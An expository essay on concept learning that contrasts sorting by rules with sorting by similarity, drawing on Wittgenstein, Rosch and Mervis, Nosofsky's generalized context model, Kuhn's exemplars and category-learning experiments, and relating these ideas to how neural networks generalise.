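# Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning, and How to Interpret What Learned Systems Represent

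## What is it to sort things by a rule, and what is it to sort them by similarity?

Concept learning is learning to group things in a way that extends to new cases, and people, animals and machines can all do it. A child who has learned the concept "dog" can recognise dogs that nobody has pointed out to her, and a program that has learned to recognise spam can sort new messages. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish two ways of doing this. A learner can apply a rule, which is a condition that a thing either meets or fails to meet, or go by similarity and group a new thing with the things it most resembles. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who imagined a child learning to tell swans from geese and ducks, held that science students learn largely by similarity. Psychologists have tested for both in people. The question of which one a learner uses now also arises for artificial neural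 networks, the programs behind current AI systems, which learn from examples and come with no statement of the criteria they apply.

The two ways of sorting can disagree about a tomato. Botanists define a fruit as a seed-bearing structure that develops from the ovary of a flower. A tomato meets that condition, so it is as much a fruit as an orange is, whatever it tastes like. A cook who doesn't know this definition compares the tomato with other produce she knows. It is savoury, goes into salads with lettuce and onions, and is rarely served for dessert, so she puts it with the vegetables. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) list 20 fruits and 20 vegetables, ordered by how good an example of its category people rated each one. The tomato comes 19th among the fruits, just ahead of the olive, and 12th among the vegetables, ahead of the potato.

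### Concepts, criteria and examples

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three positions: a concept is a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things), or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a usage closer to that of psychologists, in which a concept is the body of information a thinker uses to categorise things of some kind and draw inferences about them. The contrast between rules and similarity arises on all of these views, so it is enough here to treat a concept, or category, as a way of grouping things that extends to new cases.

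Things differ in features such as colour, weight and whether they have seeds. A criterion is a condition on features that helps decide whether a case belongs to a category. Someone who sorts by a rule uses one or a few criteria and ignores all other features. The standard example is "bachelor". On the traditional account, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is a man and unmarried, whatever his height or temperament. Each of the two conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

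To sort by similarity, the learner compares the new case with exemplars or a prototype instead of checking such a condition. An exemplar is a particular labelled case the learner has met, such as the orange at yesterday's breakfast. A prototype is a typical or average member of the category, and it need not match any member the learner has seen.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), which brought these ideas from psychology to machine learning, distinguishes the two kinds of decision by how many features they use. A rule-based decision uses the fewest features needed to separate the categories. An exemplar-based decision compares the new case with remembered ones on many or all of their features. These are two ends of a scale, and a learner who uses four features out of ten falls somewhere between them. The definition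 doesn't require the learner to be able to put the rule into words, so a person can sort by a rule about colour without noticing that she does.

### Family resemblance

The classical theory of concepts holds that concepts in general have definitions like that of "bachelor". It is attractive because one short list of conditions would explain how people learn a concept (they assemble the conditions), how they apply it (they check each one) and what it covers (whatever meets them all). But few definitions have survived scrutiny, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. For example, philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

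In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested why such searches might fail. He asked readers to look for something common to board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, instead of assuming that it must be there. Patience involves no competition between players, because one person plays it alone. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis require very different kinds of skill. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities among games, which he called family resemblances because members of a family also share different features, such as build or eye colour. He compared the concept to a thread whose strength comes from the overlap of many fibres, none of which runs its whole length.

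Wittgenstein accepted that a person can always define "game" by drawing a boundary around it for some special purpose, but he thought the word did not need a definition, since people used it perfectly well without a boundary. They explain it by describing a few games and adding "this and similar things". In his view, these examples do not stand in for a definition that the teacher has in mind but cannot express. He thought a sharp boundary would create a new concept, related to the old one but different from it, just as several sharply drawn rectangles can correspond equally well to one blurred patch of colour.

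This argument rests on one man's inspection of a few cases. Rosch and Mervis conceded that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent a feature common to a whole category, and set out to measure what ordinary people would list. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 members each. In the first experiment, 400 psychology students listed the attributes of items, with a minute and a half for each item and 20 students per item. Two judges removed plainly false attributes and credited items with ones the students had missed. Each attribute then scored one point for every member of the category that had it, so an attribute of all 20 fruits scored 20 and an attribute of only two scored 2. An item's family resemblance is the sum of its attributes' scores, so it is high when the item shares many attributes with many other members.

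Four of the six categories had only one attribute that all their members shared, and the other two had none. The one for fruit, "you eat it", does not distinguish fruit from bread. Yet the family resemblance score closely matched people's judgments of how good an example each member was. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical orderings, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, and the five least typical had none. This may explain why people feel sure that a common feature exists even when they cannot name it, since someone who thinks of oranges and apples on hearing "fruit" will find plenty that they share. In a second experiment, typical members belonged less strongly to other categories than atypical members did. The tomato fits this pattern, since it is a poor example of a fruit and a passable example of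 a vegetable.

With everyday categories, the two researchers could only measure correlations, because their students had learned the categories years before. So they also built artificial categories from strings of letters, where they could control the overlap. People found strings with more overlap easier to learn, identified them faster afterwards and rated them more typical.

None of this shows how people decide whether something is a fruit. Rosch and Mervis offered family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, not as a model of a mental process, and they expected it to hold even for categories that have formal criteria. A botanist may well consider an orange a better example of a fruit than an olive and still classify both by their seeds. Some judgments even go against similarity. Most people, including children, say that a dog remains a dog after surgeons have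 altered it to look like a raccoon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as evidence against the view that categorising is only a comparison with a prototype.

### A formula for similarity

The claim that similar things go together predicts very little until someone specifies what they are similar to, in which respects, and by how much. Prototype theories have the learner measure a new case's distance from a single prototype, while exemplar theories have the learner measure its distance from each stored case. The difference matters when a category's members fall into two clumps, say very small and very large, because the prototype, as the average member, then lies in the gap between them. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) reviews this research and reports that exemplar theories do better on artificial categories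 with complicated boundaries, but not on natural images. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths tested the theories on natural images in 2020, using more than 500,000 human decisions.

The best-known exemplar theory is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. It has two steps. The first gives the similarity of a new case x to a stored exemplar e:

similarity(x, e) = exp(−c × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

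Here d₁ is the difference between x and e on the first feature, d₂ is that on the second, and so on. The attention weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1 and set how much each feature counts. The sensitivity, c, sets how steeply similarity falls as differences grow. The online textbook chapter *Categorization* explains that c allows for people who disagree about how close two things must be to count as similar. A case identical to an exemplar has similarity 1 to it, and similarity shrinks towards zero as the differences between case and exemplar grow.

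The second step turns similarities into a choice. To find the probability that the learner puts x in a category, add up the similarities of x to all the stored exemplars of that category and divide by the sum of its similarities to all the stored exemplars of every category:

P(category | x) = summed similarity to that category ÷ summed similarity to all categories

### Four cells, three of them seen

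*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical category-learning experiment, in which people see items one at a time, guess the category of each and hear whether they were right. They then take a test without feedback that includes new items. Whether the results can show if people sorted by a rule or by similarity depends on which items the experimenter left out of training.

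*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses four kinds of item, each with two features. The first feature is A or B, and the second is X or W, just as a pebble could be green or purple, and smooth or rough. The learner sees three of the four combinations with their labels: AX and AW are each a "star", and BW is a "circle". The learner is then tested on BX.

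The rule "A means star, B means circle" fits all three labelled cases, and under it BX is definitely a circle. No rule on the second feature alone would fit, because W has appeared with both labels. The longer rule "B together with W means circle, and everything else is a star" also fits, but it makes BX a star. A learner that favours one of these rules does so because of its inductive bias, which is its preference for one way of extending the data over others that fit equally well.

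A learner who goes by similarity compares BX with AX, AW and BW. BX shares its second feature with AX, its first with BW and neither with AW. Suppose that any mismatch counts as a difference of 1, that c is 3, and that both features have an attention weight of 0.5. BX has one mismatch with AX and one with BW, so its similarity to each is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. It has two mismatches with AW, so that similarity is exp(−3), or about 0.05. The probability of "circle" is 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.05 + 0.22), or about 0.45. The first row of the table gives these values, and the other rows show how they change as attention moves to the first feature.

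| Attention weight on first feature | Similarity of BX to AX (star) | Similarity of BX to AW (star) | Similarity of BX to BW (circle) | Probability of "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Chan and colleagues describe the exemplar-based learner as split evenly between the two labels, since BX is as close to AX as it is to BW. The formula gives "circle" a probability slightly below one half because AW, though further from BX, also adds a little to the total for "star". If the learner had seen BW twice, BW's similarity to BX would be counted twice, and the probability of "circle" would rise to 0.62.

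When all the attention is on the first feature, the similarity model gives "circle" a probability of 0.91 and behaves almost as if it contained the rule. Doubling the sensitivity, c, to 6 raises the probability above 0.99. But when the attention weights are equal, the probability of "circle" never exceeds one half, however large c becomes.

Nosofsky's working assumption was that people learn to distribute attention in whatever way improves their performance. In this example, moving all of it to the first feature raises the average probability of the correct label on the three training cases from 0.86 to 0.95. A learner that only stored examples and tuned attention would therefore drift towards the answer that the short rule gives. By the feature-counting definition of Dasgupta and colleagues, that learner generalises by a rule, although it has stored only three examples and some attention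 weights. An answer of "circle" to BX is therefore good evidence about which features counted, but much weaker evidence about what the learner has stored.

### Neural networks and their criteria

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list encodes a case: the brightness of each point in a photograph, for instance, or numbers that stand for the words of a text. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and they serve as input to the next layer. The last layer yields a score for each possible answer. Once training is over the weights stay fixed from one input to the next, whereas every input produces its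 own activations. (The attention weights of the generalized context model are a separate thing, though they too set how much a feature counts.)

Training finds the weights, which start out as random numbers, so the first answers are useless. The training program feeds in a case with a known label and computes the loss, a number measuring how far the output is from the label. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. No one writes down a criterion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such systems learn but not what they learn.

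Even a network with a single unit can fit the training cases in more than one way. Suppose A is encoded as 0 and B as 1, and X as 0 and W as 1. The unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and answers "circle" if the total is above zero and "star" otherwise. With weights of 10 and 0 and a constant of −5, the totals for AX, AW and BW are −5, −5 and +5. With weights of 10 and 10 and a constant of −15, they are −15, −5 and +5. Both settings give the right answer in all three cases, but for BX the first gives +5, a circle, and the second gives −5, a star. The first setting corresponds to the short rule and the second to the long one, and scores on the training cases can't distinguish them.

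BX is an out-of-distribution case, a kind missing from the training data, which included B and X but never the two together. Users of real networks often encounter such cases. If nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by relying on the grass, and nobody will notice until it is tested on a cow on a beach. Machine-learning researchers call the association between cows and grass spurious.

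Large language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives them. This is called in-context learning. Jagadish and colleagues write that the network adapts purely through its internal activations, so its weights don't change. A language model can therefore get the three labelled cells either in training, which changes its weights, or in the prompt, and it may not generalise in the same way from both.

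Interpretability research tries to establish what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, using more than its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, examines the network's weights and activations. This is trivial for the single unit above, where a weight of 0 on the second feature means that the feature has no effect. Language models have billions of weights, and the properties that people would recognise do not always correspond to single units, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out.

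Researchers therefore rely on working assumptions, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out. They suppose that activations encode internal variables, also called features, and that successive layers combine these features in circuits, which are connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. They also suppose that the circuits amount to procedures people can understand at some level of description. If a network sorts BX by the rule "B means circle", its procedure fits on one line. A network that sorted by overall similarity to thousands of training cases would also follow a procedure, much like that of the generalized context model, but a short list of criteria would not describe it.

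## What did Kuhn think students learn from examples?

Kuhn writes in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974) that physics students regularly report reading a textbook chapter, understanding it perfectly, and then being unable to solve the problems at the end. They know the law and can do the algebra, but they can't set up the equations for the situation in the problem. The difficulty usually goes away when a student finds a way to see the problem as like one he has already solved, which leaves only the calculation to do.

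Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), takes different forms in different problems, so a student who knows it may still not be able to use it. For a falling stone it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², where s is the distance fallen and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². For two weights on connected springs it becomes a pair of equations. Kuhn therefore called f = ma a law-sketch. A student can't work out from f = ma alone which forces are at work in a new situation, yet trained physicists can often agree on the right equation for a problem that none of them has seen before. In his 1970 Postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn concluded that the main thing students gain from doing problems is the ability to see different situations as like each other.

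Kuhn used the word "exemplar" for a problem together with its solution, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum, which nearly every physics student works through. Psychologists use it in a similar way, for a remembered case with its label. Kuhn also applied the word to a bird that a father names for his child, because naming the bird is a small problem that the community has already solved.

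### From the inclined plane to the water tank

Kuhn thought that scientists solve new problems in the same way, and gave an example from the history of mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its original height on another slope, however steep. He learned to see the rolling ball as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then studied a pendulum with an extended body, such as a swinging bar. He imagined the bar as many point pendulums tied together, and supposed that the ties broke in mid-swing. Each point would then rise separately, but their common centre of gravity could rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

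Daniel Bernoulli applied this picture to water running out of a hole in a tank. In a very short time, the centre of gravity of all the water sinks a little. If each particle then moved upward on its own, as high as its speed would carry it, the centre of gravity would have to rise exactly as far as it had sunk. When a mass m of water leaves through a small hole at a depth h below the surface, the effect is the same as if m had dropped from the surface to the hole, which contributes m × h to the descent. Water that leaves at speed v can rise to a height of v²/2g, and if the tank is wide, the water still in it barely moves, so the ascent is m × v²/2g. Setting the two equal gives v² = 2gh.

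All three solutions rest on one principle, which Kuhn gives in its usual wording, "Actual descent equals potential ascent." He thought this sentence alone would be nearly useless to someone who had never met the problems, because they would not know what counts as a descent or an ascent in a tank of water.

A rolling ball, a swinging bar and a jet of water look very different, though. Someone who finds them alike ignores their shape and material and attends only to how far the weight falls and how far it could rise again. That is close to the rule end of the scale under Dasgupta and colleagues' feature-counting definition. Kuhn wrote in the Postscript that the student learns from the law-sketch which similarities to look for. So his physics examples support the claim that nobody learns to apply a law from its wording alone, but students also use the law to see how the examples are alike.

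The same doubt applies to an experimental result that *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (Bird, 2012) cites in Kuhn's favour. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found in 1981 that experts see physics problems as alike when the same principle solves them, while beginners judge by the kinds of object involved. Bird takes this to confirm that training changes which things a person finds similar. The result is also consistent with experts sorting problems by a criterion, namely which principle applies.

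### Johnny's walk

Kuhn wanted an example of learning by likeness that involved no law, and found scientific cases too complex for that. He asked readers to imagine a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds in general and robins in particular, but doesn't know swans, geese or ducks. His father points out a swan. A little later Johnny calls a goose a swan, and his father corrects him. The next time Johnny identifies a swan, he is right. He then calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more encounters, Johnny names the birds as well as his father does. He has heard no definition, though Kuhn allowed that remarks like "all swans are white" can play a part in such lessons.

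Kuhn thought the walk had reprogrammed part of the boy's nervous system. At the start, two swans looked as different to Johnny as a swan and a goose. By the end, he noticed some features more, such as the length and curve of the neck, and others less. Kuhn pictured this as a change in a perceptual space, in which each bird is a point and similar birds lie close together. The points for the three kinds of bird were mixed up before the walk and formed three separate clusters after it.

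Johnny has also learned that the space between the clusters is empty. He now expects any bird he meets to fall in or near one of them, and he expects that there are no swan-geese. Yet in Kuhn's view he hasn't needed any criterion for identifying a swan. He can point to a swan and infer that there must be water nearby, but may be unable to say what a swan is. Johnny is invented, so his story can make this account plausible but can't confirm it. Kuhn doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with so little help from verbal generalisations.

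Kuhn was in the early stages of building a computer model of the process. The machine would receive each stimulus as a string of digits and apply a different transformation to the digit at each position. The resulting numbers would fix a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are digits, and the closer two points were, the more similar the stimuli. A programmer could choose the transformations, or the machine could design them itself if it was given examples of which stimuli belong together and which belong apart. It would design them so that each group formed a cluster.

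For example, the machine might represent each bird with two digits, the first for neck length and the second for paleness of plumage. A white adult swan is (9, 8), a grey young swan is (8, 3) and a white farmyard goose is (5, 8). The adult swan is 4 units from the goose and 5.1 from the young swan, so the machine would at first group it with the goose. If the machine then doubles every first digit and divides every second digit by five, the adult swan is 8 units from the goose and only 2.2 from the young swan. Stretching one dimension and shrinking another has the same effect as shifting the attention weights in the generalized context model, although Kuhn also allowed other transformations.

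Kuhn noted that the machine, like Johnny, needs labels, and that some sets of stimuli will not form clusters under any transformation. One example is the set of two-digit strings of 0s and 1s, when the category is "both digits are the same". Because the machine transforms each position separately, 00 and 11 are always opposite corners of a rectangle, further from each other than from 01 or 10. A neural network with several layers can learn this category because its units combine inputs before transforming them. Apart from that difference, Kuhn's proposal resembles supervised machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit labelled cases. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) points out this resemblance.

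### Why not draw a boundary?

Many philosophers of science held that scientists connect their terms to the world by correspondence rules, which state when a term applies. Such a philosopher could accept everything Kuhn said about Johnny's walk and still propose giving Johnny explicit criteria by drawing a boundary around each cluster and stating where it lies. Kuhn replied that there are infinitely many places to draw the boundary and that every choice has a drawback.

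Suppose the geese Johnny has seen have necks of 30 to 40 centimetres, and the swans 60 to 70. A tight boundary would define a swan as a waterfowl with a neck of 60 to 70 centimetres. If the next swan had a neck of 72 centimetres, Johnny would see at once that it was a swan, but the definition would exclude it. A wide boundary would make every waterfowl with a neck over 50 centimetres a swan and every other one a goose. Every waterfowl would then have a name, but Johnny would lose the knowledge that no birds fall between geese and swans, and would have a name for a bird with a 51-centimetre neck, which he will probably never see. The philosopher could add a function giving the likelihood of a bird at each neck length. Kuhn answered that this would only bring back the sense of similarity that the boundary was supposed to replace.

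A compromise might set neck lengths at 55 to 80 centimetres for swans and 25 to 45 for geese. This would work for a while. If Johnny then met a swan with a 56-centimetre neck, it would fit, but the next one might be slightly shorter and fall outside the range. So he should lower the minimum for swans to about 50 and, to preserve the gap, lower the maximum for geese too. Since any new bird could require such changes, Kuhn doubted that Johnny would be wise to let philosophers draw boundaries for him.

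Kuhn was right about the tight and wide boundaries, but his objection that boundaries must be constantly redrawn is less fair. He wrote that the original sense of resemblance would handle every new bird without adjustment, but a learner who remembers a new swan has also made an adjustment, since he then compares other birds with it. Some similarity models also lose the knowledge of the gap. In the generalized context model, a bird with a two-metre neck has almost no similarity to any stored bird, yet the model would classify it as a swan with near certainty because it is even less like a goose. The low summed similarities show that the bird is strange, but the final probability, which is a ratio of those sums, does not. A learner that kept only the probabilities would therefore lose the knowledge of the gap, just as one with wide boundaries does.

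Kuhn's second argument against replacing examples with rules is based on Ohm's law, I = V/R (current equals voltage divided by resistance). Suppose a group of physicists measures voltage and current with separate instruments, and a philosopher wants to state the rule by which they apply the word "resistance". He could define resistance as voltage divided by current, which makes Ohm's law true by definition. Or he could define it as whatever is measured by a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that compares an unknown resistance with known ones. The law would then be a claim about nature that could turn out false. Both definitions may fit everything the group has done so far.

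One of the physicists then applies a higher voltage than anyone has used before, and finds that the ratio of voltage to current gradually changes. Under the Wheatstone bridge definition, she has discovered that Ohm's law fails at high voltages. Under the other definition, Ohm's law cannot fail, so she has discovered that resistance depends on voltage. The group would go on to do different research depending on which definition it used. Kuhn concluded that even a philosopher who succeeds in constructing rules that fit a group's past practice should be very wary of calling them the group's own.

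The philosopher is in the same position as the learner who has seen AX, AW and BW and must label BX. The warning applies to any criteria inferred from past behaviour, including the behaviour of a neural network, although with a network one can test the criteria on new inputs. It also applies to similarity, because two sets of transformations could group all of Johnny's birds correctly and disagree about the next one. The Ohm's law case therefore gives no reason to prefer a reconstruction in terms of similarity to one in terms of rules. Kuhn granted that he had not proved that no adequate set of rules exists, and doubted that anyone could. He relied more on what he saw of scientists. Their textbooks contain very few correspondence rules, and when a philosopher asks scientists for some, they tend to deny that such rules matter or to give ones that differ from person to person.

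Kuhn also accepted that rules are sometimes the right tool. On his account, sorting by likeness alone works only where there are gaps between the kinds. If Johnny met a series of birds that filled the gap between swans and geese, he would have to use a definition to divide them. And if he had independent reasons to think that colour reliably identifies waterfowl, he might well adopt the generalisation that all swans are white, because it would save him time and he could draw logical conclusions from it.

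### Similar in what respect?

Everything is similar to everything else in some way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this point against appeals to similarity in general, and Kuhn regarded it as a truism. Yet Kuhn insisted that when someone says two problems are alike, we must not ask in what respect, even though the question seems natural. An answer would provide criteria of resemblance that a teacher could simply state, and solving problems would then be mere practice in applying them.

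His own computer model makes this hard to accept. A programmer can read the transformations that the machine has learned. In the two-digit example, they give a difference in neck length ten times the weight of an equal difference in plumage, which answers the forbidden question. Kuhn even named the length and curve of the neck as features that the walk had brought out for Johnny. The boy seems to have criteria after all, though he cannot state them.

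Kuhn gave two replies in the Postscript. The first was that recognising likeness may be involuntary, like a heartbeat, even if science might one day fully explain how the brain does it. He argued that applying a rule implies being able to disobey or misapply it, and Johnny cannot choose to see a swan as a goose. This is a fair point about rules in the sense of instructions. But a rule can also be a condition that determines what Johnny sees the bird as, and his lack of control doesn't show that no such condition exists. The second reply was that the rules would have to describe the light reaching Johnny's eyes, whereas he is aware only of what his brain has made of it. That would explain why Johnny cannot find his own criteria, but he could still have them.

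Part of Kuhn's position survives these objections. Someone who knows that necks count ten times as much as plumage still can't tell whether a bird with a 50-centimetre neck is a swan unless he also knows the birds Johnny has seen. The transformations supply the respects in which birds are alike, but a rule also needs a limit, such as "longer than 55 centimetres". So Kuhn was wrong to think that answering the question would immediately produce rules, and he had no need to forbid asking it. How well a rule would describe Johnny depends on what the transformations keep. If they shrink everything except neck length to almost nothing, "a swan is the one with the long neck" will predict nearly all of his answers in the park. If they keep twenty features at similar strength, there may be no short rule that predicts his answers as well.

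### Whose criteria?

As a historian, Kuhn could not find enough rules shared by all members of a scientific community to explain why they agreed so readily about their research. Andersen, Barker and Chen take up this problem and read the story of Johnny as part of a theory of concepts. On their reading, different people can pick out the same birds by different features. A child might go by colour and the shape of the beak, his teacher by the beak and the length of the neck, and a third person by neck and body size. Each would have criteria, but no criterion would be common to all three. They would agree about every bird in the park but could still disagree about an odd one elsewhere.

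Andersen and colleagues also stress that Johnny learns from differences as much as from similarities. Farmyard ducks and geese can both be white, so he has to learn what separates them, and he learns the three kinds of bird together, as a set of contrasts. Andersen and colleagues represent what he learns with frames, a notation from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame lists attributes of birds, such as neck length and body size, with their possible values, and records which values go together. Among wild waterfowl, for example, a long neck requires a large body. Frames preserve Kuhn's idea that students learn that some combinations don't occur, but they do so by listing the respects in which birds differ, which Kuhn had wanted to avoid.

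They cite typicality ratings like those Rosch and Mervis collected as evidence that the definitional view of concepts is untenable. But their own survey includes ratings of number concepts, which mathematicians define exactly, so typicality ratings alone can't show that a concept lacks a definition.

Bird objects that Kuhn wasn't offering a theory of concepts. He points out that *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* never mentions Wittgenstein and says little about meaning, and he thinks the birds stand in for physics problems. He adds that the resemblance need not be family resemblance, since nothing in the story rules out a feature that all swans share. Bird thinks Kuhn was describing a trained habit of recognition, like that of an art expert who can tell who painted a picture but can't say exactly how. Such experts can be wrong. Max Friedländer, an art historian, trusted his first glance, and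 only about half of his attributions have held up. Bird thinks these judgments improve with careful study but still rest on likeness to known works.

He also cites neural networks that learn from examples to recognise faces or filter spam as proof that this kind of learning can succeed and need not be irrational. He acknowledges that this doesn't show whether scientists work this way. It also doesn't show whether the networks rely on similarity or on rules they have learned.

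Kindi argues in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that it is a mistake to contrast exemplars with rules. She draws on Wittgenstein, who noticed that a child who sees a piece of blue cloth and hears "blue" could take the word to mean the colour, the texture or the shape. A verbal rule would not settle the matter, because the child would need further rules to interpret its words, and so on without end. Training with examples stops this regress by showing the child how people actually apply the word. Once the child follows this practice, the sample serves as a standard of correct use, and in that sense it has set a rule. Kindi also distinguishes physics from law, where a judge compares the details of a new case with those of an earlier one. A student who has learned projectile motion can forget the numbers in the worked example.

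On this reading, Kuhn rejected the general prescriptions of philosophers, such as "confirm your hypotheses", but not rules as patterns of practice. This fits his remarks about textbooks well and explains why students need examples even when they already have the law. Kindi goes further and holds that Kuhn was doing philosophy rather than psychology, apart from some early experiments in that direction. This is harder to reconcile with the Postscript, where Kuhn wrote that he meant his account of sensation literally and that it was at the very least a hypothesis about vision that researchers should investigate by experiment.

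## Are rules and similarity two different ways of learning in people?

Psychologists were running experiments on this question before Kuhn wrote about Johnny. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published a study of how hard it is to learn different groupings of the same eight objects. If people learned purely by overall likeness, groupings that keep similar objects together should be easier to learn than groupings that split them up, but the study found a clear exception.

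### Eight objects, six problems

Each of the eight objects has three features with two possible values, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). The learner sorts the objects into two categories and gets feedback after each answer. There are 70 ways to divide the objects into two groups of four. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six of these differ in structure, because dividing the objects by colour is the same problem as dividing them by size.

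In a Type I problem one feature is enough, so squares might go in one category and triangles in the other. Type II requires two features, so black squares and white triangles might form one category and white squares and black triangles the other, regardless of size. A Type IV category might contain every object with at least two of the properties large, black and square. This is a small family resemblance category, with the large black square as its most typical member and no property common to all four members. In Types III and V, one feature gives the right answer for six objects and the wrong answer for the other two. In Type VI, changing any single feature of an object moves it to the other category, so the learner more or less has to memorise all eight.

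Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the experiment with 120 students, who learned two problems each. A student stopped after at least 32 correct answers in a row, or after 400 trials. The error rates below are averages over all 400 trials, on the assumption that students who finished early would have made no more mistakes.

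| Problem | Relevant features | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1 | 1.0% |
| Type II | 2 | 3.2% |
| Type III | 3 | 6.1% |
| Type IV | 3 | 6.5% |
| Type V | 3 | 7.5% |
| Type VI | 3 | 14.3% |

The order matches that of 1961, and the differences among Types III, IV and V were too small to be reliable. People learn Type II faster than Type IV, which is awkward for explanations based on similarity. Each object has three near neighbours that differ from it in one feature. In Type IV, on average half of an object's near neighbours share its category, but in Type II only a third do.

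Suppose that a learner in the generalized context model has stored all eight objects and that the sensitivity, c, is 3. With attention spread evenly over the three features, the average probability of a right answer is 0.69 for Type IV and 0.61 for Type II, which is the wrong order. But size is irrelevant in Type II, so the learner can ignore it. If attention is split evenly between shape and colour, the probability for Type II rises to 0.70, just above Type IV. When c is 6, the gap widens, with 0.91 for Type II and 0.84 for Type IV.

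Shepard and his colleagues had suggested that people learn where to direct their attention. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted several models to the students' learning curves, and the best fit came from ALCOVE, which extends the generalized context model by learning its attention weights from trial to trial. The experiment therefore counts against similarity with fixed attention, but it doesn't show that people who learn Type II mentally represent a rule.

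The advantage of Type II is also less certain than it once seemed. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports an online version of the experiment with 228 people, in which Types II and IV had similar learning curves. When the experiment was repeated with a quiz to check that people understood the instructions, 73% mastered Type II and 56% mastered Type IV, although the curves were still close. Kurtz and colleagues have argued that the size of the advantage depends on how strongly the instructions emphasise verbal rules. If they are right, the classic result is partly due to experimenters encouraging people to look for a rule.

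### A coin, a pizza and a perfect rule

Other experiments put the two kinds of judgment in conflict. In 1989 Lance Rips asked people how large a quarter (the US coin, about an inch across) could be, and how small a pizza could be. He then described a round object halfway between the two sizes. People judged it more likely to be a pizza but more similar to a quarter. Pizzas come in many sizes, but the mint makes every quarter the same size, so someone who knows this can rule out the quarter even if the object is closer to it in size.

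Smith and Sloman argued in 1994 that categorisation departs from similarity only under special conditions. They found that people categorised purely by similarity when the descriptions were rich in characteristic attributes and nobody had asked them to think aloud. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* reports that, under these same conditions, people's knowledge of causal relationships between attributes affected their categorising much more than their similarity ratings. So categorising can't depend only on rated similarity, but the people in this study may not have been using a rule either. Their causal knowledge could instead have changed how much weight they gave to each attribute.

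In 1991, Allen and Brooks gave people a rule for classifying imaginary animals. An animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. The rule was always correct, and people knew that they should use it. After they had practised with it, they classified new animals, and similarity to the practice animals still affected their answers. Someone might call an animal a builder because it looked almost the same as a remembered builder, even though it had fewer than two of the features.

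In *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) saw two weaknesses in this experiment. A rule that requires two features out of three is equivalent to comparing each animal with a prototype that has all three, so it practically prompts people to judge by similarity. The rule is also awkward to apply, and people who struggle with it may fall back on memory.

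They therefore tested 91 students with simpler rules about line drawings made of six parts. About half the students had a rule that mentioned one part, and the others had a rule that required three: a curly line on top, inverted triangles on either side and a central cross. The students studied 12 practice drawings and then classified 96 new ones. The new drawings that obeyed the rule differed from a practice drawing in either one or three parts, none of which the rule mentioned. A person who checked only the rule would treat both kinds alike.

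With the one-part rule, the students made errors on 2.8% of trials, and resemblance to a practice drawing had no reliable effect on how quickly or accurately they accepted drawings that obeyed the rule. With the three-part rule, they made errors on 7.6%. Among drawings that obeyed this rule, they wrongly rejected 46 that closely resembled a practice drawing and 61 that did not. They also took longer to judge those without a close resemblance, by 110 milliseconds in the first of four blocks of trials (1,276 against 1,166) and by 37 in the last (939 against 902). The students were clearly using the rule, since they got over 90% of answers right, but the practice drawings still affected how easily they applied it.

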